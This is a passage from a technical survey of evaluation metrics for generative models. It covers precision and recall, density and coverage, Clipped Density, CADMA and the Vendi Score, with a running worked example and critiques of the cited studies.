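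Minimum matching distance is the average distance from each real shape to its nearest generated shape, so it is the same as the generalisation distance. Its abbreviation, MMD, also stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Bad samples can leave the distance unchanged, because a generated shape affects it only if it is the nearest one to some real shape.

To compute the coverage score, the evaluator matches each generated shape to its nearest real shape, however far away, and reports the fraction of real shapes with at least one match. In the worked example, Half matches three of Train's six values. Off-target also matches three if each 19 is assigned to 8 rather than 30, which is equally close. Both score 50%, although none of Off-target's values is realistic.

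The third score, 1-nearest-neighbour accuracy, is a simple classifier two-sample test. The evaluator pools the real and generated shapes, finds each shape's nearest neighbour, and predicts that the shape comes from the same set as that neighbour. The ideal accuracy is 50%. Unrealistic samples raise it because they tend to be closest to each other, and dropped modes raise it because the real shapes in those modes have only real neighbours.

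*Evaluating Latent Generative Paradigms for High-Fidelity 3D Shape Completion* (Humt, Hillenbrand and Triebel, 2025) uses this accuracy instead of the first two scores. It compares three generators on test shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects. The accuracies ranged from 58.5% to 59.1% for chairs and from 82.2% to 91.1% for cars, so all three generators produced cars that were much easier to tell from real data than their chairs were.

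The accuracy against Train, counting ties as half right, is 83% for Off-target, 50% for Half, 25% for Fresh and 0% for Copier. Half gets the ideal score only because the sample is small. Train's three upper values all have neighbours from Train, but in the lower range Train and Half are so interleaved that most predictions are wrong. With large samples, the model behind Half would score about 67%, and the one behind Fresh 50%.

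Copier's 0% is different because it would stay at 0% with a larger training set. Each value's nearest neighbour is its own copy in the other set, so every prediction is wrong. An accuracy far below 50% against the training set can therefore indicate copying, provided that real held-out data do not score equally low. Humt and colleagues mark lower accuracy as better in their tables, as is common, but lower is better only down to 50%. Because they use test shapes as the reference, their scores would not show whether a model had copied its training shapes.

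## Precision, recall, density and coverage

Mean nearest-neighbour distances have no natural scale, whereas precision and recall are fractions between 0 and 1. Precision is the fraction of generated samples that fall where real data occur, and recall is the fraction of real examples that fall where the model generates samples. The main difficulty is estimating these two regions from finite samples.

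### One overlap, a whole curve

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues introduced the pair in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), because models with similar FIDs can fail in opposite ways. They split the real distribution P and the model's distribution Q into a shared part μ and two remainders. The survey *Comparison and Analysis of Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) gives the definition, here with a for precision and b for recall:

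P = b μ + (1 − b) ν_P

Q = a μ + (1 − a) ν_Q

The remainder ν_P is what the model misses from the real distribution, and ν_Q is what it produces that is not in the real distribution. For the model behind Half, μ is the lower range, which is everything the model produces (a = 1) but only half of the real distribution (b = 0.5).

Usually more than one split is possible. Suppose a model puts 90% of its samples in the lower range and 10% in the upper one. If μ is the model's own distribution, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If μ is the real distribution, recall is 1 and precision is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A split in between gives 0.6 for both. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore report a curve of precision against recall.

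Their algorithm groups the features into clusters and compares the shares of real and generated images in each. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that it fails on StyleGAN with truncation, a setting that trades variety for image quality. Of four versions of the generator, the most heavily truncated had the best images but received the lowest precision score. This is probably because truncation packs many samples into a small region, which can form a cluster without any real images.

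*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) keeps the curve and estimates it with a trained classifier. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, later showed that most of the scores below fit the same framework and recovered a full curve for them. Most evaluators report only the highest precision and the highest recall on the curve. Both are 1 for the 90% model, so these two numbers don't measure proportions.

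### A ball around every example

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate the two extreme values directly. They need the support of each distribution, i.e. the region where it has any probability, and they approximate it with balls:

1. Encode equal numbers of real and generated images. The original version uses VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.
2. Around each real image, draw a ball that reaches its kth nearest neighbour among the other real images.
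3. Take the union of these balls as the estimated support of the real data.
4. Precision is the fraction of generated images that lie in at least one ball.
5. For recall, swap the two sets: draw the balls around the generated images and count the real images inside them.

"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" recommends k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. A smaller k leaves holes in the estimated support, and a larger k extends it into regions with no data.

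Relaxing the truncation lowered precision and raised recall, as expected. At full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. The two metrics also distinguished between failures that FID could not. Two versions of StyleGAN had almost equal FIDs, but one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces that were nearly all distorted. BigGAN had a good FID for the ImageNet classes "Lemon" and "Broccoli" but very low recall. Images within these classes vary little, so a model can miss much of that variation and still produce images close to the real ones in feature space.

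The next table applies the method to the worked example, with k = 1 and Train as the real data. Points on the edge of a ball count as inside. The last two columns are scores defined below.

| Set | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Fresh | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Off-target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

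Every value in Train is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, so the balls around Train cover everything from −4 to 12 and from 26 to 42. All the values of Fresh, Copier and Half fall inside these ranges, and none of Off-target's do. Precision therefore measures the fidelity of all four models correctly, though as usual it doesn't detect copying.

Recall is less convincing. Fresh misses two of Train's values, 0 and 30, because its balls happen to stop at 1 and 31. Held-out also scores only 0.67, even though it is real data, while Copier scores 1.

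### How two outliers earn perfect recall

Off-target also has perfect recall, although it never produces a realistic value. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The four 19s are duplicates, so each has a neighbour at distance zero and a ball of radius zero. They cover nothing but the number 19.
2. The nearest neighbour of 45.59 is 19, at a distance of 26.59. Its ball runs from 19 to 72.18 and contains 30, 34 and 38.
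3. The nearest neighbour of −7.59 is also 19, again 26.59 away. Its ball runs from −34.18 to 19 and contains 0, 4 and 8.
4. All six real values lie in a ball, so recall is 6/6.

Without the two outliers, recall would be zero. The farther a generated sample is from its nearest generated neighbours, the larger its ball, so a few stray samples can cover real data that no generated sample is close to.

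The same thing happens to precision when the outlier is in the real data. If Train also contained the value 100, that value's nearest neighbour would be 38, and its ball would run from 38 to 162. A model could then scatter its samples anywhere in that interval and have a precision of 1.

### Density and the coverage score

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed one replacement for each score. Density is meant to cure precision's weakness for real outliers. It counts how many real balls contain each of the M generated samples, and divides by k:

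density = (1 / kM) Σⱼ (number of real balls that contain yⱼ)

With k = 5, a sample that lies only in the huge ball of one real outlier adds 1/5 where it would add 1 to precision. A sample in a crowded region lies in several balls and adds more. (With k = 1 the correction does nothing, since a single ball is then enough for full marks.)

Coverage is meant to fix recall's vulnerability to generated outliers. It is the fraction of balls around real samples that contain at least one generated sample. Density and coverage use balls only around real samples, so generated outliers can't inflate either score. In the worked example, the closest Off-target sample is 3.59 outside the nearest ball around a Train sample, so Off-target's coverage is 0. The evaluator also computes the balls only once per data set, whereas recall needs new ones for every model.

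When Naeem and colleagues added the most outlying StyleGAN samples to the rest, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

The other advantage is a known value for a perfect model. Consider one real example and all the other points, real and generated, sorted by their distance from it. Its ball is empty of generated samples only if the k nearest points are all real. If the two sets have the same distribution and the same large size, each of these points is real with probability 1/2, so the expected coverage score is

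1 − 1/2^k.

For two large samples of equal size from the same distribution, expected coverage is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5, whatever the data or the number of features. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 images each for the real and generated sets because this puts expected coverage above 0.95. Expected density is exactly 1. There is no general formula for expected precision or recall, and two identical 64-dimensional Gaussians scored only 0.68 for precision and 0.67 for recall.

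The worked example exceeds these values because Train's numbers are evenly spaced. Every point in either range lies in at least two balls, which doubles density and leaves no ball empty. Density can also exceed 1 in practice, and is then hard to interpret.

The coverage score can still be high when a model generates values in the wrong proportions. Park and Kim point out in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* that one generated sample can lie in many real balls. Suppose a model returns 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 34. Only one of these six values is in the upper range, but it lies in the balls of 30, 34 and 38, so the coverage score is 1.

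Naeem and colleagues gradually shifted samples from nine of ten clusters to the tenth. Coverage fell gradually, but recall did not change until the tenth cluster held about 90% of the samples. In a similar test with real ImageNet photographs, Vashist and colleagues increased the share of photographs from a tenth of the classes from 10% to 90%. Recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740, although it should have fallen.

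### Counting only typical examples

A different remedy is to leave outliers out of the support. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, define the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that holds a fraction α of its probability. With α = 0.9, it contains the most typical 90% of the data. Then

- α-precision is the probability that a generated sample lies in the α-support of the real data;
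- β-recall is the probability that a real example lies in the β-support of the model.

At α = β = 1, these are ordinary precision and recall. The evaluator computes them for all values of α and β between 0 and 1, which gives two curves. If the model is perfect, a fraction α of its samples falls in the α-support, so both curves are diagonal lines. Alaa and colleagues also prove that if both curves are diagonal, the distributions are identical.

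"How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?" illustrates α-precision with a collection of cat photographs, mostly orange tabbies and calicos with a few caracals. A model that generates mostly caracals, but also some tabbies and calicos, has perfect precision and recall in the ordinary sense because its support matches that of the real data. Its α-precision curve lies below the diagonal because few of its samples are typical of the collection.

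To get a single number, they measure the average gap between the curve and the diagonal:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα.

A model that always returns the most typical real image has an ordinary precision of 1. Its P_α is also 1 for every α above zero, so the average gap is 1/2 and the integrated score is 0, the worst possible value. A low score is reasonable for this model, but every image it returns is realistic, so the integrated score doesn't measure fidelity alone.

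The α-support is hard to find in practice, so Alaa and colleagues train an encoder that places typical examples near the centre of a sphere and unusual ones near its edge. The scores depend heavily on this step. Without the encoder, a sphere centred on the mean of Train would have its centre at 19, and four of Off-target's six values would count as perfectly typical.

### Probabilities in place of balls

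Park and Kim keep the neighbourhoods but remove the hard edge. For a generated sample at distance d from a real example, they set the probability that the example "supports" the sample at 1 − d/R, or zero beyond R. They combine the probabilities from all real examples as if these were independent,

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

and average the result over the generated samples to get P-precision. P-recall swaps the sets. The radius R is the same for every example, 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth nearest neighbour, so an outlier can't have a ball of its own size.

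This helps with Off-target. R is 10.6 for its six values when calculated from the nearest neighbour instead of the fourth. Only 0 and 38 are within that distance of any of them, each with a probability of 0.29, so P-recall is 0.10, compared with 0.47 for Fresh.

The softer edge makes P-precision less sensitive to small shifts. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) gradually moved a 32-dimensional Gaussian away from an identical one and found that P-precision barely changed at first.

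### Why shrinking looks like fidelity in high dimensions

In the worked example, moving a model's values slightly outwards or slightly inwards would have similar effects on its scores. With many features, the two directions can have opposite effects. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) demonstrates this with real and generated data spread over the surfaces of two spheres with the same centre. As the generated sphere grows from nothing and passes the real one, precision and recall should both rise and then fall, as they do in two dimensions. In high dimensions, precision is close to 1 while the generated sphere is inside the real one and drops to 0 as soon as it is outside, and recall does the opposite.

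A rough calculation explains the result. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about √2, or 1.41, apart. Since this holds for nearly all pairs, even the nearest neighbour is not much closer, and the ball around each real point has a radius of about 1.41. A generated point at distance r from the centre is about √(1 + r²) from each real point.

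| Radius of generated sphere | Distance between real and generated points | Radius of real balls | Radius of generated balls | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0 | 1 |

The model with radius 1.1 is much closer to the real data, yet its precision is about 0 and the other model's is about 1. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove that precision tends to 1 for samples inside the sphere and to 0 for samples outside it, as long as the number of real examples grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions. No real data set is large enough to break that condition when there are thousands of dimensions.

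The proofs cover only spheres. Simulations with cubes and Gaussians gave the same pattern, and the reported results on CelebA and CIFAR-10 images are consistent with it. It is harder to say how strong the effect is for a given encoder, since image features may vary along far fewer directions than their number suggests. Still, an increase in precision after truncation may come partly from samples moving towards the centre, even when the images also look better.

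The direction of the error depends on which set the balls are centred on, so their remedy is to pair each score with a complement that centres the balls on the other set. The complement of precision is the fraction of generated samples whose own ball contains a real example, and the complement of recall is coverage. Symmetric precision is the smaller of precision and its complement, and symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and coverage. Off-target's symmetric recall is min(1, 0) = 0, which is correct.

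Symmetric precision is also flawed, because its complement depends on how tightly the generated samples are packed. In a control experiment, Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs against a fixed reference set of 10,000 images. Symmetric precision fell from 0.50 to 0.25 to 0.17 as the scored set grew from 10,000 to 30,000 to 50,000 images, while ordinary precision stayed at 0.51. Using equal set sizes avoids this failure, but Salvy and colleagues found that symmetric precision also falls when a set of real images loses classes without changing size.

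### What fits inside the balls

Vashist and colleagues argue that a deeper defect of all these scores is that the balls contain a lot of space with no data. In their simplest example, the real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon of radius 1 in the plane. The generated data are the centre and the five corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and about 12% larger.

With k = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18, the length of a side. The centre is at distance 1 from every real point, so it lies in all five balls. Each corner of the larger pentagon is 0.66 from its two nearest real points and lies in two balls. Precision is therefore 1, and density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. Recall, the coverage score and both symmetric scores are also 1. The two sets have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

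Five real points are too few to tell whether the real data lie on a pentagon or fill a disc, and if they fill a disc, all six generated points are plausible. The example is therefore a weaker criticism than it looks, but it does show that ball-based scores can't detect a gap narrower than the typical spacing between real examples. This spacing can be large in feature space.

The second experiment tests this with 5,000 web images from the LAION-5B collection. Vashist and colleagues encoded each image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise and decoded the result, which visibly damaged the image. They compared the damaged images with the clean ones using DINOv2 features and k = 3.

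| Noise level | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage score | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 31.38 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 32.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 34.11 |
| 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 34.96 |

The ball-based scores barely change, while the average distance rises by 11%. But this test is unusually easy for the damaged images because the reference set contains their clean originals, and each damaged image only has to stay within the ball around its original. Generated samples have no originals in the reference set, so the scores may be more sensitive to their defects than this table suggests.

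The third experiment varies k while comparing 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2 with 10,000 real images, using Inception-v3 features. The last column gives the coverage that Naeem and colleagues' formula predicts for a perfect model.

| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage score | Expected for a perfect model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
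| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vashist and colleagues see the steep rise as evidence that k is a critical setting that evaluators have to tune each time. That is a fair complaint about precision and recall, but coverage rises exactly as its formula predicts. It is more worrying that the coverage of iMF-XL/2 matches that of a perfect model at every k, because this means that coverage detects no fault in the model with these features.

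A control with real images is also needed to interpret the other columns. At k = 1, 10,000 real photographs scored a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.52. The model's precision of 0.52 is therefore as good as that of real data, but its recall of 0.44 shows a modest loss of coverage.

Vashist and colleagues also make a weaker objection, that recall stays at about 0.5 when the set of real photographs grows from 10,000 to 50,000 images, even though a denser set covers the reference images better. A score that describes a model shouldn't depend on how many samples the evaluator draws, but Chamfer-Coverage does. Recall also correctly fell from 0.71 to 0.36 when they reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 100. Recall is less reliable when there are duplicates. When every image appeared five times, all the balls at k = 3 had radius zero, and recall was exactly 0.

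In their comparison of trained generators with DINOv2 features, one-step IMM had a recall of 0.38 and DiT-XL/2 with 250 steps had 0.35. IMM was much worse on every other measure, including precision (0.09 against 0.26). This pattern would be expected if scattered, unrealistic samples have large balls, as in Off-target.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues found the outlier problem in real data. They scored 50,000 images from RESFLOW, an older generator trained on CIFAR-10, and got a density of 2.47, more than twice the value of a perfect model. Of the 50,000 real balls, 48,373 contained no generated image, but four contained more than 10,000 each. These four were centred on odd images, such as a ship in an almost uniformly grey picture and a horse that seems to have two legs.

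Their Clipped Density changes the density score in three ways:

1. It cuts every radius down to the median radius, if it is larger.
2. It caps the contribution of each generated sample at 1, so that samples in crowded regions can't make up for bad ones.
3. It divides the average by the score of the real data, computed with each example left out of its own ball, and caps the result at 1.

For RESFLOW, the first step alone reduced the score from 2.47 to 0.00.

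Clipped Coverage keeps the original balls but counts the generated samples in each one, which makes it sensitive to proportions. A real example scores 1 if its ball contains at least k generated samples. Otherwise, its score is the number of generated samples in the ball divided by k. The average of these scores is hard to interpret because a perfect model would get only about 0.75 with k = 5 and large samples. Salvy and colleagues therefore derived the expected average when a fraction x of the samples is useless and the rest are perfect, and they use this curve to convert the average into 1 − x.

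The conversion also gives the right answer for a case it was not designed for. With large samples, the model behind Half puts twice as many samples as it should into half of the balls and none into the others. The average is 0.47, which converts to 0.5. A model that produces perfect samples half the time and noise otherwise also averages 0.47, and so also scores 0.5. Clipped Coverage therefore can't distinguish missing part of the data from producing noise. Clipped Density would, because it should be 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

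In Salvy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure that fell linearly as they replaced real images with noise. They conclude that a score has an absolute meaning, so 0.4 is equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. Their tests support this for mixtures of real images and noise, which they calibrated the score for. But the samples of an actual generator are usually somewhere between perfect and useless. A model whose images all differ slightly from real ones can also score 0.4, but that wouldn't mean 60% of its images are bad.

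The best scores for trained models were about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet, roughly in order of training set size. Models may learn better from more data, but the score itself may also depend on the data set, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance gets the perfect Clipped Density score of 1.0. Its average before the final cap was 0.63, while the other entries in the table imply about 0.39 for real images. Its samples are far more concentrated in crowded regions than real photographs, and the cap turns this into a perfect score. Clipped Density still fails several of Räisä and colleagues' sanity checks, including one that changes only the sample size.

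### CADMA: one partner for each example

*CADMA* (2026), published in November, attacks the problem of proportions by pairing. A generated sample may lie in many real balls, but it can serve as the partner of only one real example:

1. Draw a ball around each real example, and cut its radius down to the average radius if it is larger.
2. List every pair of a real example and a generated sample inside its ball.
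3. Choose as many of these pairs as possible without using any example or sample twice. A standard matching algorithm finds the exact maximum.
4. Divide the number of pairs by the number of real examples. The result is the capacity-aware coverage.

Two further scores describe the points without a partner. The dropping score is the fraction of real examples that have a generated sample in their ball but no partner. The collapse score is the number of generated samples that lie in a real example's ball but have no partner, divided by the number of real examples.

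The model that returned 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 34 had a perfect coverage score. With k = 1, CADMA finds three pairs in the lower range and one in the upper, so capacity-aware coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. Two real values in the upper range and two generated values in the lower range remain unpaired, so both leftover scores are 2/6, or 0.33.

For Half, capacity-aware coverage and the collapse score are both 0.5, but the dropping score is 0, even though Half has dropped an entire mode. The dropping score leaves out examples whose balls contain no generated samples, and none of the upper balls contains any. The dropping score alone therefore misses the clearest cases of mode dropping. The paper states this exclusion in a footnote and accounts for complete absence through reduced coverage.

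The researchers compared the scores with the values they should have had as samples moved to a single mode or turned into outliers. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Score | Gaussians, one mode favoured | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, one class favoured | CIFAR-10, outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Coverage score | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
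| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

CADMA and Clipped Coverage are both much better than recall and the coverage score. CADMA has the lower average error, 0.027 against 0.035, but Clipped Coverage does better on Gaussians with outliers, and most of the gaps are small. A stronger reason to prefer CADMA is that it can be used to tell why a score is low. Its collapse score rose when samples concentrated in one class and stayed low when they became outliers, while Clipped Coverage can't distinguish the two cases.

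*CADMA* also describes the method as insensitive to k. In its test on two matching sets of CIFAR-10 images, scores are stable between k = 40 and k = 80 but too low when k is small. The controlled experiments therefore use k = 70. The comparisons of trained generators on ImageNet, FFHQ and bedrooms use k = 20, which is below the stable range, so their absolute values may be too low.

In one of these comparisons, raising guidance from 1.5 to 4 in DiT-XL/2 increased precision from 0.731 to 0.926, as expected. Capacity-aware coverage also rose, from 0.786 to 0.826, although stronger guidance makes images within a class more alike. The researchers attribute this to more samples falling inside real balls, where they can find partners. Capacity-aware coverage therefore rewards fidelity too, so a higher value doesn't establish that a model's output has become more varied. Here only the collapse score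 showed that the samples had crowded together, rising from 0.042 to 0.145.

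## Measuring the variety of a sample without reference data

Recall and the coverage score need real examples to compare with, and sometimes there is no suitable set. Nobody can collect all the good answers to "Write a metaphor about time". *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes two other cases. Two companies may train face generators on different private collections, and an outsider comparing the generators has neither collection. Other models learn from a single image and should produce more variety than it contains, so a score that rewards matching the training data would penalise them for doing so. In all these cases, evaluators can still measure how much the generated samples differ from one another.

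### The Vendi Score

The simplest measure is the average dissimilarity between two samples, but it soon stops responding to new kinds of sample. If a model produces m equally common kinds with nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 50 to 100 only raises it from 0.98 to 0.99. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a better scale from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. Their score doubles in both cases. The evaluator computes it as follows:

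1. Choose a kernel k(x, y) that equals 1 for identical samples.
2. Use it to compute the similarity of every pair of the n samples, and arrange the results in an n-by-n matrix K.
3. Divide the matrix by n.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares of a whole.
5. Compute the entropy of these shares and exponentiate it:

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

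In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), Pasarkar and Dieng proved that if the samples form groups of identical items, and items from different groups have similarity 0, each group has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the samples. The score is therefore 1 for n identical samples, whose only non-zero eigenvalue is 1, and n for n wholly different samples, whose eigenvalues are all 1/n. Partial similarity gives scores in between. For example, two samples with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75.

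In the worked example, suppose that equal numbers have similarity 1 and all others 0. Off-target contains the number 19 four times and two other values once each, so its eigenvalues are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Its score is exp(0.868), or 2.38, although it has six samples. Every other set contains six different numbers and scores 6. This kernel is crude because it treats 2 and 3 as no more alike than 2 and 37, so the last column uses the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 5.

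| Set | Vendi Score, equal or not | Vendi Score, Gaussian kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train, Copier | 6 | 3.99 |
| Held-out, Fresh | 6 | 3.08 |
| Half | 6 | 1.71 |
| Off-target | 2.38 | 2.38 |

Half now has the lowest score because its values all lie in one range. Copier scores higher than Fresh because Train's numbers happen to be evenly spaced and the score cannot penalise copies.

The Vendi Score can detect duplication that average dissimilarity misses. Friedman and Dieng used both to score 2,500 valid molecules from each of several generators. A hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model, ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi Score. Most pairs of its molecules were unlike each other, but the sample also contained clusters of exact or near duplicates.

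### How much rare items count

Pasarkar and Dieng generalised the score to a family with an adjustable order q:

Vendi Score of order q = ( Σ λᵢ^q )^(1/(1−q)).

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Raising the order shifts weight from rare items to common ones. With the equal-or-not kernel, Off-target scores 3 at order 0, which counts the different values. It scores 2.38 at order 1, 2 at order 2 and 1.5 at order infinity, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

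A score of intermediate order can detect a missing rare kind better than one of the lowest order. Pasarkar and Dieng took a simulated sample of a small molecule's shapes and removed one shape that made up about 1% of it. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed noticeably, while those of very low and very high order hardly changed. Scores of very low order also respond to slight variation within the common kinds, which can hide the loss.

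They recommend order infinity for detecting duplicates, which is reasonable because a large group of duplicates raises the largest eigenvalue and lowers the score. They also found that image models with high scores of this order tended to produce samples closer to their training data, and attributed this to duplicates around training images. But duplicates should lower the score, so this explanation conflicts with the definition. The correlation is not evidence that a reference-free score can detect copying.

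At order 2, the score is also known as the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, and it has a simpler formula:

RKE = 1 / (average of k(x, y)² over all pairs, including each sample with itself).

*Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) uses this score to estimate the number of modes. Computing the score requires no eigenvalues, so the time grows with n² instead of n³.

### Choosing the kernel and the sample size

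An effective number can only be interpreted alongside its kernel. Friedman and Dieng scored real ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using the cosine similarity of Inception features. The score was 43.93, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes, because photographs from different classes still have similar features. For three-digit images with 1,000 possible combinations, they instead used the class probabilities from a digit classifier, and the real data scored 943.7. Two GANs that produced all 1,000 combinations scored 746.7 and 866.6, so the score showed a loss of variety that counting combinations had missed.

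The kernel also determines how many samples the Vendi score needs. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) computed the score for growing sets of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity on 768-dimensional DINOv2 features, it levelled off at about 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising at 20,000, about the most standard hardware can handle. RKE had nearly settled before 10,000 with either kernel, and Ospanov and Farnia proved that its error with n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whatever the kernel.

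For the ordinary Vendi Score, they propose keeping only the t largest eigenvalues and adding the same amount to each so that they sum to 1 again. A sample size proportional to t is then enough for a stable score, but this score measures a different quantity, because the discarded eigenvalues may include those of rare items. Comparisons should therefore use the same kernel, the same t and the same number of samples.

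If the similarity is an inner product of d features, the evaluator can compute exactly the same score faster from the eigenvalues of a d-by-d matrix, in time proportional to d²n.

### Why noise can look diverse

Off-target scores higher than Half with the Gaussian kernel, although all of Half's values are realistic and none of Off-target's are. A model that returned 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 would score 6, the maximum. Unrealistic images can also score highly. Two images of random noise differ at almost every pixel, so a kernel that compares pixels gives them a low similarity, and a set of n such images can score close to n. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting a quality measure alongside the score.

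Fowl and colleagues tried to build a score that ignores noise. They take a network with random weights, train a second network to predict its output on some of the samples, and test the prediction on the rest. The score is the difference between the training and test errors, divided by their sum. Varied samples should score higher because they are harder to predict from one another. A class of real ImageNet photographs scored far higher than uniform random noise, but this test covered only one class and one type of noise. The researchers also want varied but unrealistic images to score high, so quality must still be measured separately.

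*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of language models, counts diversity only to the extent that it adds valid and useful outputs. Where validity is easy to check, as with molecules, evaluators can discard invalid samples before computing the Vendi Score and report how many they discarded.

### Variety from the prompts and variety from the model

A text-to-image model can get a high Vendi Score merely because its users wrote varied prompts. To remove their contribution, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, also measure the similarity of the prompts. They define the similarity of two prompt–output pairs as the similarity of the prompts times the similarity of the outputs. Then

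Conditional-Vendi = Vendi Score of the pairs / Vendi Score of the prompts.

Suppose two models each return one picture of a dog and one of a cat, equally often, and the kernel is again 1 or 0. Both have an ordinary Vendi Score of 2. If the first model received the prompts "a dog" and "a cat", its prompt-image pairs have a score of 2 and its prompts also have a score of 2, so dividing the first by the second gives a Conditional-Vendi of 1. If the second model received "an animal" every time, its prompts have a score of 1 and its Conditional-Vendi is 2. The ordinary score always equals Conditional-Vendi times a second factor, which measures the variety related to the prompts and is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

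Jalali and colleagues tested this with up to ten kinds of animal drawn by Stable Diffusion XL. The ordinary score rose with the number of kinds whether or not the prompts named the animal, but Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when they didn't. They also tested 20,000 short stories from the language model Llama 2, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.3. A higher temperature makes the output more random, and Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.38 to 49.60.

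Conditional-Vendi depends heavily on how the evaluator measures prompt similarity. If the kernel treats all n prompts as wholly different, the prompt-output pairs are wholly different too, and Conditional-Vendi is n/n = 1 for any model. Computing a Vendi Score for each prompt's outputs and averaging the scores avoids this problem but requires many more samples per prompt.

### Measuring variety in text

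The older measures for text count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the generated texts divided by the total number of n-grams. BLEU is a translation score based on the n-grams that a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the generated texts, each scored with the others as references, so lower values mean more variety.

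Both respond to wording rather than meaning. "The film was great" and "I loved this movie" share no words, so distinct-1 is 1, the maximum. The Vendi Score has the same problem if its kernel counts shared n-grams. With that kernel, Friedman and Dieng found an average score of 4.88 for five human captions of the same picture, close to the maximum of 5.

Encoders that represent meaning can help, but the choice of measure still matters. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The best was Graph Entropy, which is computed from a graph of the encoded sentences. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared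 with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than both. The study's results changed considerably with the encoder, so the exact ranking of the measures may not hold for other encoders.

### How alike language models' answers are

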